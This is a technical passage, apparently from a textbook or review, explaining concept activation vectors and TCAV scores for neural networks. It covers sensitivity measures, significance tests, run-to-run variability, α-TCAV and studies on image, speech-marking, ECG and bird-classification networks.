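Labroo and colleagues use the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the CAV, which gives the sensitivity when multiplied by the gradient's length. They average 1 minus this cosine, so a value of 1 means no sensitivity, a value below 1 means that the concept raises the output, and a value above 1 means that it lowers it. This measure discards the gradient's length but keeps the size of the cosine as well as its sign.

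Applied to the same five inputs, these measures do not even agree on the direction of the effect:

| Measure | Value | Neutral value | Apparent effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 0.60 | 0.5 | raises it |
| Mean sensitivity | −0.048 | 0 | lowers it |
| Positive share of the total | 0.46 | 0.5 | lowers it |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | −0.07 | 0 | lowers it |
| Average of 1 minus the cosine | 0.97 | 1 | raises it |

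Most of these values are close to neutral, although the individual sensitivities run from 0.88 to −1.20. No single number describes this class well.

### Relative CAVs

Related concepts tend to have similar CAVs. Striped and dotted pictures both contain high-contrast patterns, so a CAV trained on striped pictures against random ones may point partly towards patterns in general. To find out whether stripes in particular matter, Kim and colleagues replace the random reference set with dotted pictures. The resulting relative CAV points from dots towards stripes. With more than two concepts, the reference set for each one contains the pictures of all the others.

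A relative score ranks concepts, and an analyst shouldn't interpret it as an absolute effect. The difference of means makes this easy to see. If m_s, m_d and m_r are the average activations for stripes, dots and random pictures, then

m_s − m_d = (m_s − m_r) − (m_d − m_r).

Before the relative CAV is scaled to length one, the derivative along it is therefore the derivative for stripes minus the derivative for dots. If these are 3 and 2 for every zebra picture, both concepts raise the zebra logit, and both have a TCAV score of 1 against random pictures. Against each other, however, stripes score 1 and dots score 0. Swapping the two sets of pictures reverses the CAV, so the two relative scores add up to 1 unless some inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero.

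### Models with numerical outputs

Some networks output a number, such as an exam mark, instead of choosing a class. The derivative works the same way, with the output in place of the logit, but no class label determines which inputs to count. In a Captum text tutorial, the network outputs one number for a sentence's sentiment, the concept is "positive adjectives", and the reference sets are snippets of poetry. The concept scored high on three favourable sentences about films and plays and low on three unfavourable ones. The choice of inputs can therefore reverse the conclusion about the same output, although three sentences of each kind are too few to establish anything about this network.

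Wei, Gales and Knill adapted CAVs to look for bias in the automatic marking of speaking tests. Examiners can't mark enough extra tests to check for every possible bias, but CAVs can suggest which biases to look for. The researchers tried the method on an ordinary system and on one to which they had deliberately added a bias. According to their abstract, published by the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2021), a strong bias that CAVs detected in the training data matched the bias in separate tests marked by experts.

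Labroo and colleagues extended this in 2026 to two newer networks that mark a business-English test from 0 to 6. One is based on the language model BERT and receives only a transcript, while the other is based on the speech recogniser Whisper and receives the audio as well. They included proficiency as a check, because a marking system ought to respond to it. The BERT system's results, on the scale where 1 means no sensitivity, were:

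| Concept | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Gap in examiners' marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level A2 or above | 0.81 | 0.46 | +2.51 |
| First language Dutch | 0.91 | 0.52 | +0.82 |
| First language Gujarati | 1.03 | 1.10 | −0.45 |
| Female | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.00 |

The last column is the average mark of speakers with the attribute minus that of the other speakers. The system's marks rise along the Dutch direction, but human examiners also gave Dutch speakers higher marks, so this is not in itself evidence of unfairness. The result for women is the only one in the table without such a gap to explain it, but it deserves little weight. The classifier separated women from men with a balanced accuracy of 51.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The cosine between the "female" direction and the gradient was also only −0.11, while a random direction in the second hidden layer, which has 20 activations,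 typically has a cosine of about 0.22, positive or negative.

The same consideration complicates comparisons between layers. Cosines with random directions shrink as the number of dimensions grows, so sensitivity may appear to increase from the first layer to the second partly because the number of activations drops from 600 to 20. A sign count would have been even less informative, because a linear output follows the second layer. Every speaker therefore has the same gradient there, and the TCAV score would be 1 for both proficiency and Dutch.

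In the Whisper system, a classifier identified a speaker's gender with 85% balanced accuracy from the activations at the input to the final layers. The sensitivity measure was 1.02 for gender and 0.83 for proficiency at level A2 or above. Those activations evidently encode gender, but the mark hardly changes along the direction the classifier found.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, GoogleNet and Inception V3. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, and reported mostly relative scores. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a race concept to "ping-pong ball", in line with an earlier finding by other researchers. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output,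 while stripes already had an effect in earlier layers.

These results are plausible, but that is weak evidence when nobody knows what the networks rely on. The dumbbell result has somewhat better support. In the experiment with 30 pictures per concept, "arms" ranked as the most important concept for "dumbbell", and earlier researchers had found that images generated to excite the network's dumbbell unit showed dumbbells with an arm attached.

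The team also sorted pictures by their similarity to a CAV to check what it had captured. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had picked up business clothing.

Kim and colleagues designed the caption experiment to compare TCAV with a known answer, which was again a network's accuracy on pictures without captions. They used the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers from the saliency-map study, and four networks trained with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, the caption always matched the picture. At 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word, which made captions a less useful clue. They made the image concept from each class's pictures, and the caption concept from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

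All four networks classified cabs well without captions, and the image concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the image concept's score. This match is encouraging, especially for cucumbers, where the score had to change across networks to match the accuracy.

But the experiment covers only three classes and four networks, and the paper plots the comparison for only two of the classes. The ground truth is also approximate. A network that classifies captionless cabs correctly has learned to recognise cabs, but it may still rely on the caption when there is one. Since the image concept for cabs consists of pictures of cabs, a positive effect on the cab logit is easy to predict. The experiment shows that TCAV can track a large shift in what a network relies on, but it doesn't estimate how often TCAV would be wrong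 in subtler cases.

In the saliency-map study, 50 workers did barely better than guessing (52% against 50%). The study used only the networks with 0% and 100% caption noise. Each worker completed six tasks (three classes with two kinds of map each) and rated the importance of the image and the caption on ten-point scales. Whenever one kind of map led workers to the right answer, the other kind did not. The study shows a weakness of saliency maps, but it doesn't test whether people understand TCAV any better, because the workers never saw TCAV scores.

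Finally, Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs that doctors use for that grade had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 had a fairly high score. The team could confirm separately from TCAV that the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, so the score suggested a possible cause of this error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to reduce the weight the network gives that sign at level 1. The team did not try this, so they did not test whether the aneurysms caused the errors.

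## Testing whether a TCAV score differs from chance

Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV. If an analyst labels thirty random photographs "concept" and thirty others "reference", a linear classifier will still find a boundary between them, and the zebra class will have a TCAV score along the normal to that boundary, which may be as high as 1. Kim and colleagues proposed a significance test to guard against meaningless CAVs, and other researchers have since used several different tests. These tests have different null hypotheses, none of which is that the network ignores the concept.

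### The published test

The published test keeps the concept set and varies the reference set. For stripes and zebras, the analyst draws a new set of random pictures, trains a new CAV on them and the same striped pictures, and computes a new TCAV score. Kim and colleagues typically repeat this 500 times, on the grounds that a meaningful concept should give consistent scores. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores. If n runs give scores with mean T̄ and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

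t = (T̄ − 0.5) / (s / √n).

The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the mean of n runs typically falls from its long-run value. If the null hypothesis is true and the long-run value is 0.5, a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about 5% of the time with 500 runs. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, m. They set m = 2, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. The mean T̄ is the multi-run TCAV score, which *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces to the official implementation.

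When the two sets used to train a CAV are random, equally large and from the same source, its score averages 0.5. Swapping the sets reverses the CAV and therefore the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of T becomes 1 − T (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero), and both orders are equally likely. A single random CAV can still score far from 0.5, especially at layers followed only by linear operations, where every score is 0 or 1.

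### The test in the released code

The code that accompanies the TCAV paper compares the concept's scores with the scores of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. *Best of both worlds* points out this inconsistency with the paper in a footnote, and its team followed the code after consulting Kim and colleagues. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes the same procedure. The analyst trains one group of CAVs on the concept against random images and a control group on random images against other random images, then runs a two-sided t-test on the two groups of scores.

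Many researchers use Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads:

t = (T̄_c − T̄_r) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_r²/n_r),

where c stands for the concept's CAVs and r for the random ones. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, train 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same concept set and a different random set, and make the random CAVs from pairs of random sets. They count a concept as meaningful if p is below 0.01. They also report that the mean random score is often very close to 0.5, as the symmetry predicts.

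The two tests therefore check almost the same thing, but the code's version is usually harder to pass because the random mean is uncertain too. Suppose 500 concept CAVs have a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the scores of 500 random CAVs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (standard deviation 0.29). The t-statistic is 4.47 against a fixed 0.5 but about 1.46 against the random CAVs, which is not significant. With 2,000 runs of each kind, the latter would rise to about 2.9.

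Both tests compare averages, and the average of 500 scores is far more precise than any single score. A concept's average can therefore differ clearly from the random average even when its typical score would be unremarkable for a random CAV. If the concept's mean score in this example were 0.7 instead, Welch's t would be about 14.6, but 60% of the random CAVs would have scores at least that far from 0.5.

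### Shuffling the concept labels

A permutation test can compare the concept's score with individual scores rather than with their average. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, propose one that shuffles the labels of the example pictures. Applied to a TCAV score, it works like this:

1. Train a CAV with the true labels and measure how far its score is from 0.5.
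2. Shuffle the labels "concept" and "reference" among the same pictures, so that each set becomes a mixture.
3. Train a CAV on the shuffled sets and measure how far its score is from 0.5.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times (500 in their experiments).
5. The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the true one.

Extra shuffles make the p-value more precise, but they don't push it towards zero as extra runs do in a t-test. The test is useless at a layer followed only by linear operations, because all the distances there are 0.5 and p is always 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their TCAV experiments.

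Pfau and colleagues tried the tests on two pairings that they expected to be unrelated in GoogleNet: colour with aprons, and texture with great white sharks. The t-test declared every result significant. Their own method did so for 5% of the colour results and 13% of the texture results, and for none after a Bonferroni correction. But it differs from TCAV in two ways, since it also replaces the derivative with the change in the class probability after a step of fixed length along the CAV. For the sharks, they separated the two changes:

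| Null distribution | Significant with TCAV's sensitivity | Significant with a fixed step |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Random directions | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | 60% | 13% |

The permutation test helped a great deal, but with TCAV's own sensitivity it still flagged 60% of the results as significant. Pfau and colleagues count these as false positives, but acknowledge that this is an assumption, because nobody knows whether GoogleNet uses texture to recognise sharks. The table also shows that random directions are too easy a comparison. Unlike a random direction, a CAV fitted to shuffled labels still depends on how real activations vary.

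The permutation test in *Best of both worlds* uses the CAV's accuracy instead of the TCAV score:

1. Resample the example pictures 100 times to make 100 slightly different training sets.
2. For each one, train a CAV with the true labels and ten more with shuffled labels.
3. Measure how well each CAV classifies pictures that were not in its training set.
4. Count how often a shuffled CAV does at least as well as the true one. If the proportion is below 0.05, the layer encodes the concept.

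This test screens out CAVs before the analyst interprets their scores. The analyst can also compare the sensitivities along the shuffled CAVs with those along the true CAVs, for a whole class or a single picture.

Some researchers use "permutation test" to mean shuffling finished scores. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, pool 200 concept scores and 200 random scores, reassign them to the two groups 10,000 times, and check how often the difference in means is at least as large as the observed one. This avoids Welch's assumptions about the distributions' shape, but it still compares means, so each extra run makes it more sensitive.

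### From "significant" to "used"

The null hypotheses are easiest to compare side by side:

| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| t-test against 0.5 | With this concept set, the long-run mean score is 0.5 |
| t-test against random CAVs | The concept's mean score equals the mean score of random CAVs |
| Shuffled labels, accuracy | The true labels are no easier to predict from the activations than shuffled ones |
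| Shuffled labels, score | The true labels give a score no further from 0.5 than shuffled ones do |

The accuracy test checks whether the layer encodes the concept. The other three tests involve the logit, but a significant result from them doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose a layer encodes stripes so clearly that the CAV barely changes from one reference set to the next. The score then barely changes either. It can differ from 0.5 even when the network ignores stripes, and if it does, a t-test with enough runs will reject the null hypothesis.

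In the earlier two-number example, the TCAV score along the decoder was 0 even though the output ignored stripes, and every run would give that same score. *Best of both worlds* reports a similar result in a trained network, where a colour concept passed the test even though the network's predictions ignored colour.

A non-significant result does not prove that the network ignores the concept. The analyst may have used too few runs, or the CAV may point in a different direction in each run. The concept can also have opposite effects on different inputs, which can leave the score at 0.5, and more runs will not make that score significant.

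### The number of runs

An analyst can choose the number of runs freely, at the cost of computing time. If the mean stays at 0.52 and the standard deviation at 0.1, the t-test against 0.5 gives:

| Runs | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2.00 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 4.47 | 0.00001 |

The concept raises the logit for 52% of the inputs in every row.

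With many runs, even a TCAV score close to 0.5 can differ significantly from it. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, De la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) scored 15 landscape concepts, such as hedgerows and roads, in networks that predict from drone imagery whether stoneflies or caddisflies are present at a site. They used three networks for each kind of insect and tested each score, the mean of 500 runs, against 0.5. All 90 scores were significant, including 0.44 for hedgerows and 0.55 for permanent grassland in one of the caddisfly networks. Those two scores had standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.08, which give t-values of about −9.6 and 14.

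The 90 also include every score from a network that predicted caddisflies so poorly that the team calls it unreliable and its scores ecologically meaningless. The test can't detect poor predictions because it only examines how the network responds to a direction. When every concept passes, the test also doesn't help the analyst choose between concepts.

A smaller standard deviation has the same effect as more runs. Aslam and colleagues found that estimating the CAV differently made the scores less variable and more significant, which they present as an advantage. If the standard deviation in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.02, ten runs would be enough to make 0.52 significant, with a t of 3.16. More consistent scores are useful, but they can still be wrong in the same way on every run.

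### Runs that are not independent

The standard error s / √n is correct only if the runs are independent. De la Brosse and colleagues drew 500 random patches for each run from a pool of 1,450, so two runs shared about 172 patches on average. Pairing random sets causes a similar problem. Ten sets make 45 pairs, but each set appears in nine of them, so the 45 scores contain less information than 45 independent scores would.

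Even a weak correlation matters when there are many runs. If every two scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their mean is

(s / √n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.05 (a made-up but modest value) and 500 runs, the correction factor is about 5.1, and the t statistic falls from 4.47 to 0.88. More runs would hardly change the corrected t, because the standard error never falls below s√ρ. In a t-test that ignores the overlap, the p-value would keep shrinking as runs were added.

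A test that redraws only the reference set has a larger omission, which is the variation due to the choice of concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues treat the CAV as a random vector whose distribution depends on both the concept examples and the reference examples. De la Brosse and colleagues had just 20 patches showing ponds and other surface water. For stoneflies in one network, that concept scored 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the 500 runs. The choice of random patches evidently made no difference, but the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the score would change with another 20 patches of water.

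Jennah and colleagues address this by redrawing both sets. Their network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows of heart recordings. In each of 200 trials, they drew up to 300 windows that show the concept and up to 300 that do not. This is better than reusing one concept set in every trial, but the draws still come from one pool of recordings and can overlap.

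### Many concepts, layers and classes

An analyst who tests ten concepts at five layers for four classes runs 200 tests. If every null hypothesis were true, a threshold of 0.05 would produce ten significant results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 200, to 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Kim and colleagues corrected for only two tests (m = 2), which is far too few for a search of this size.

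Permutation tests need more shuffles to reach such low thresholds. If the true labels count as one of the possible arrangements, as is usual, 500 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.002, and a p-value of 0.00025 requires about 4,000. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of permutations must grow in proportion to the number of layers tested.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05k/m, and counts every result up to that position as significant. Jennah and colleagues apply it to nine comparisons (three concepts at three depths). If all nine p-values were 0.04, all nine results would be significant under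 Benjamini–Hochberg, but none would be under Bonferroni, which would have a threshold of about 0.006.

Neither correction helps if the analyst drops the non-significant results before summarising. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) tests a "dog" concept at several layers of a ResNet50, rejects scores with p above 0.01, and reports the average of the rest. If four layers score 0.90, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.50, and only the first is significant, the reported average is 0.90, while the average over all four is 0.60. When every layer is reported, the scores may also disagree. In a skin-cancer network, Nicolson and colleagues found that the score for "ruler" was above the random mean at one layer and below it at another. The CAVs at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either, and they drew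 no conclusion about rulers.

### Effect sizes and other networks

Reporting the size of the effect makes it clear when a significant difference is tiny. The simplest measure is the mean concept score minus the mean random score, with a confidence interval. In the example that compares 500 independent runs with a fixed 0.5, the 95% interval for the mean score runs from 0.511 to 0.529, which excludes 0.5 but is within three percentage points of it. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.2 for any number of runs, but this standardised measure becomes very large when the scores hardly vary, as with the patches of water.

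An interval computed from one network cannot show what result another network would give. Jennah and colleagues trained their network five times with different random seeds and repeated the whole analysis, using CAVs built from windows without fibrillation. Of the nine combinations of concept and depth, only two gave significant results in the same direction in all five networks. Four gave a significant result in the first network, which served as the reference, and a significant result in the opposite direction in at least one other. In the remaining three, the significant results agreed in direction, but one or two networks gave a non-significant result. For example, the distance to a change of rhythm, measured early in the network, significantly raised the output in two networks and significantly lowered it in three. The study used one architecture and one collection of recordings, so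 the rate of reversals may be different elsewhere. Still, a claim about how such networks detect fibrillation needs evidence from several trained networks, even when 200 CAVs are computed from one of them.

TCAV scores can also be compared with those from a network that could not have learned the task. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on skin images after shuffling the melanoma labels. Its largest TCAV effect was 0.83 times the median of the largest effects in the real melanoma classifiers. The shuffled classifier's logits barely varied between images, with a standard deviation of 0.12 against 2.1 to 3.4 for the real ones, but TCAV scores don't reflect this difference because they count only the signs of the directional derivatives. The ratio is rough because they ran TCAV on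 only one such classifier. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large distance from 0.5 as evidence that a network has learned to use a concept for its task.

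## Why TCAV scores vary between runs

Two analysts can study the same network with the same striped pictures and get TCAV scores of 0.7 and 0.5 because they drew different random pictures for the reference set. The first would conclude that stripes raise the zebra logit, and the second that stripes make no consistent difference. Wenkmann and Garreau show in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) that a larger reference set makes the CAV more stable but may not stabilize the score, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

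### How fast a CAV settles

The difference of means is the easiest case. Keep the concept set fixed, so that its average activation m_c never changes, and draw N reference pictures at random. Only m_r then varies between runs, and the average of N independent pictures has 1/N times the variance of a single picture. Adding up the variances of all the CAV's entries gives

total variance of (m_c − m_r) = tr(Σ_r) / N,

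where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the reference activations and tr adds up its diagonal entries. Ten times as many reference pictures therefore give a tenth of the variance.

Logistic regression has no such formula, so Wenkmann and Garreau prove a limit theorem instead. They keep the number of concept pictures fixed while N grows, because labelled examples are scarce (about 50 per concept in Broden, a widely used collection) and random pictures are plentiful. Let w_N be the weights fitted with N reference pictures, and w_∞ the vector they approach. The theorem states that √N(w_N − w_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. It has four assumptions:

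1. The reference activations surround the average concept activation, so that a non-negligible share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
2. The classifier's constant b falls at a suitable rate as the reference pictures come to outnumber the concept pictures (N · exp(b) approaches a fixed number).
3. The fitted weights approach a fixed vector as N grows.
4. Extremely large activations are rare enough, which is always true if the activations are bounded.

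The theorem thus assumes that the CAV converges. Under one further technical condition, it implies that the CAV's variance falls as 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau derive the same rate for SVMs. Because the gradient g of any one input is fixed, the variance of that input's sensitivity, gᵀ Cov(w) g, also falls as 1/N.

These results leave out the choice of concept pictures. When both sets are random samples, the covariance of the difference of means is, as Schnoor and colleagues show in *Concept Activation Vectors*,

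Cov(w) = Σ_c / n_c + Σ_r / n_r.

If there are 50 concept pictures and the two covariance matrices are equal, going from 50 reference pictures to 500 cuts the variance by 45%, and an unlimited number would cut it by only 50%. Reducing it further requires more concept pictures. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau found that adding concept examples generally stabilises the CAV. Runs that redraw only the reference set don't measure the variance that comes from the choice of concept pictures.

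More runs also cannot show how a different pool of reference pictures would affect the scores. With enough pictures, the difference of means approaches the average concept activation minus the average activation of the pool, so a different pool can lead to a different CAV however many pictures the analyst draws. Schnoor and colleagues warn that the choice of pool is rather arbitrary, and they demonstrate the risk with an attack. For three classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they chose which sign the sensitivities of each class should have, then manipulated the CAV to produce as many of those signs as possible. This changed the distribution of the sensitivities and the TCAV scores. The attack is a worst case and doesn't show that an ordinary change of reference pictures would have such an effect.

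### Inputs with a sensitivity near zero

Let μ be the value that one input's sensitivity approaches as N grows, and σ²/N its variance between runs. If the sensitivity is normally distributed, the probability that it is positive in any one run is

Φ(√N μ / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An input with μ/σ = 0.1 is positive in 84% of runs when N = 100, and in practically all of them when N = 10,000. With μ/σ = 0.01, the figures are 54% and 84%. If μ is exactly zero, the input is positive in half of the runs for any N.

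Wenkmann and Garreau call inputs whose sensitivity is at or near zero borderline points. All inputs share one CAV, so even a small change in the CAV between runs can make borderline points with similar gradients change sign together. Suppose 70 of 100 zebra pictures always have a positive sensitivity, 10 always have a negative one, and 20 are borderline. If those 20 changed sign independently, the TCAV score would have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If they all change sign together, the score is 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.9 in the other half, for a standard deviation of 0.1.

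In the extreme case, only linear operations follow the layer, and the directional derivatives for all examples in the class change sign together, as in the "necktie" experiment by Aslam and colleagues.

The variance of the score stops falling only if μ is exactly zero for some inputs. When μ is small but not zero, the sign of the input's sensitivity eventually stops changing between runs, but this can take more pictures than anyone would use. For example, with μ/σ = 0.01, the sensitivity is two standard errors from zero only when N reaches 40,000.

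### Measurements on four kinds of data

Wenkmann and Garreau measured the variability in networks for images, tables, text, and images paired with text:

- ResNet-50, an image classifier, with the class "zebra" and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted".
- A small network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with the concepts "male" and "female".
- A BERT network that judges whether film reviews are favourable, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts. They also tested the language model SmolLM2.
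- CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, here zebra pictures with the caption "a photo of a zebra". They also tested LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures.

They varied N from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value with a different reference set each time, and repeated the whole experiment ten times. For most settings they fitted the curve a/N + b to the variance, where b is the part that does not depend on N. The values below come from those curves. If the variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would be 30 times smaller at N = 300 than at N = 10.

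| Network and layer | CAV method | Reduction in CAV variance, N = 10 to 300 | Standard deviation of TCAV score, N = 10 | Same, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | SVM | 1.6 times | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Logistic regression | 6.9 times | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, layer 2 | Difference of means | 21 times | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| BERT, layer 4 | Logistic regression | 4.8 times | 0.24 | 0.15 |
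| BERT, layer 4 | Difference of means | 30 times | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, layer 8 | Logistic regression | 6.2 times | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Income network, input layer, "female" | SVM | 1.2 times | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that CAV variance falls approximately as 1/N in all their settings, while the variance of the score stays roughly constant in most of them, largely because of borderline inputs. The fitted curves support a weaker conclusion, because the variance of CAVs from a classifier falls by much less than the 30 times expected under 1/N. At N = 300, most of the remaining variance is the curve's constant term, b. These CAVs may be converging slowly, or fitting the classifier may add some randomness. Slow convergence is more likely on the income data, where changing the random starting point of the fit made almost no difference.

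With the difference of means, the variance falls at a rate much closer to 1/N, and the score also becomes more stable. In BERT, the standard deviation of the score falls by a factor of 5.5, matching the square root of 30 that 1/N predicts. The plateau therefore seems to come partly from CAVs that have not yet stabilized. Borderline inputs can still make scores unstable in principle, but an analyst with unstable scores should try the difference of means before concluding that such inputs are the cause.

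In further tests on the income network, the choice of layer, the scaling of the activations, the strength of the penalty and the optimiser all affected the variance, though more reference examples still reduced it. A stronger penalty gave more stable CAVs. Enough examples for one network may therefore be too few for another.

### Averaging several runs

When the supply of reference pictures is fixed, multi-run TCAV divides them into s batches, one for each CAV. Averaging s independent, equally variable scores divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed that the variance falls as s grows by dividing 2,000 random pictures into different numbers of batches. They recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable TCAV score. If an analyst instead needs a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from a network, they recommend using the difference of means with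 as many reference pictures as possible.

Splitting has a cost, because each CAV is noisier. With n pictures per batch, the probability that an input has a positive sensitivity is Φ(√n μ/σ), which is closer to 0.5 than it would be with all the pictures together. For an input with μ/σ = 0.04, the long-run average is:

| Pictures per batch | Long-run average vote |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 0.655 |
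| 500 | 0.814 |
| 2,500 | 0.977 |

Averaging over more runs with the same batch size brings the average closer to the expected score for that batch size, but does not change the expected score. Two studies with different batch sizes can therefore report different scores for the same weak concept, even if both average over thousands of runs.

### α-TCAV

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues train one CAV on all the pictures and change how much each input contributes to the score. An input with sensitivity S adds Φ(αS) to the average instead of 0 or 1. A large positive sensitivity still counts as almost 1 and a large negative one as almost 0, but a sensitivity near zero counts as about 0.5. A concept the network ignores therefore no longer gets the same score as one that lowers the logit. The constant α sets how steep the function is. As α grows, α-TCAV approaches the ordinary sign count, and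 as α approaches zero, every contribution approaches 0.5.

To choose α, they assume that for one fixed input, S follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is now the whole sampling budget. The average vote is then

Φ(αμ / √(1 + α²σ²/N)).

They single out two values:

α\* = √N / (σ√(s − 1)) and α† = √N / σ.

With α\*, the average vote is the same as in multi-run TCAV with s batches. With α†, the vote is the probability that μ is positive, given the observed S and a flat prior, under which every value of μ is equally plausible beforehand. α\* and α† are equal when s = 2. With more batches, α\* gives votes closer to 0.5 than α† does.

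In this example, an input has √N μ/σ = 0.4 (for example, μ = 0.04, σ = 1 and N = 100), and multi-run TCAV uses five batches of 20 pictures. The input's true sensitivity is positive, so the ideal vote is 1. The table gives the mean and variance of each method's vote and its expected squared distance from 1. The last column gives the expected squared distance with 25 times as many pictures, which raises √N μ/σ to 2.

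| Method | Mean | Variance | Squared error | Squared error with 25 times the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, sign only | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 | 0.023 |
| Multi-run TCAV, five batches | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 | 0.065 |
| One CAV, α\* | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 | 0.050 |
| One CAV, α† | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With 100 pictures, the sign alone does worse than always answering 0.5, and the other three methods do only slightly better. Averaging cannot make up for a CAV this noisy. With 2,500 pictures, the sign alone and α† do equally well, while multi-run TCAV and α\* have errors more than twice as large because their scores are still pulled towards 0.5.

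In both cases, α\* has the same mean as multi-run TCAV but a lower variance. For the difference of means, the CAV from all the pictures is the average of the five batch CAVs. Many different sets of five batch CAVs have that average, and the α\* vote is the expected multi-run vote across all of them. It therefore removes the randomness from splitting the pictures into batches. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the variance of multi-run TCAV equals the variance of the α\* score plus a term that cannot be negative. For an input with μ = 0, α\* reduces the variance by about a third.

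The result also holds for the average over a whole class, even though all the inputs share one CAV. It assumes independent, normally distributed activations, batches of equal size and a known covariance matrix. In practice the analyst has to estimate the covariance, so the result no longer holds exactly.

### A separate scale for each input

Some inputs have noisier sensitivities than others, so a single α would be too steep for some and too flat for others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its own standard error:

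tᵢ = Sᵢ / τᵢ, with τᵢ² = gᵢᵀ Cov(w) gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient at input i. The vote is Φ(κtᵢ), with κ = 1 for the α† version and κ = 1/√(s − 1) for the α\* version. Multiplying the CAV by a positive constant changes Sᵢ and τᵢ by the same factor, so the vote stays the same.

For difference-of-means CAVs, the calculation is simpler than the formula suggests. Take the dot product of gᵢ with the activation of every example picture. Sᵢ is the mean of these numbers over the concept set minus their mean over the reference set, and

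τᵢ² = s_c² / n_c + s_r² / n_r,

where s_c² and s_r² are the variances of the same numbers within the two sets. So tᵢ is Welch's t-statistic for the difference between the two sets, measured along one input's gradient, and there is no need to compute a covariance matrix with millions of entries.

An α-TCAV class score near 1 means that the sensitivities are almost certainly positive, but it doesn't show whether the concept's effect is large. α-TCAV takes the size of a sensitivity into account only relative to its noise. The t-statistic grows with the number of pictures, so with enough pictures even a tiny positive μ gives a vote close to 1.

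### The bird-image experiment

Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on CUB, a collection of labelled bird photographs. They used ten attributes as concepts and ten bird classes, and repeated the procedure for three networks trained with different random seeds. They used sampling budgets of 40, 160 and 400 pictures. For each setting, they drew 250 samples and gave every method the same ones. Multi-run TCAV split each sample into five equal batches. They computed every CAV as a difference of means.

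The reference direction was a CAV from a separate set of pictures. An input counted only if its sensitivity along that direction was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero, so that its sign was reasonably certain. Each method's Brier score was the average squared difference between its vote for an input and the reference sign, written as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and always voting 0.5 would give 0.25.

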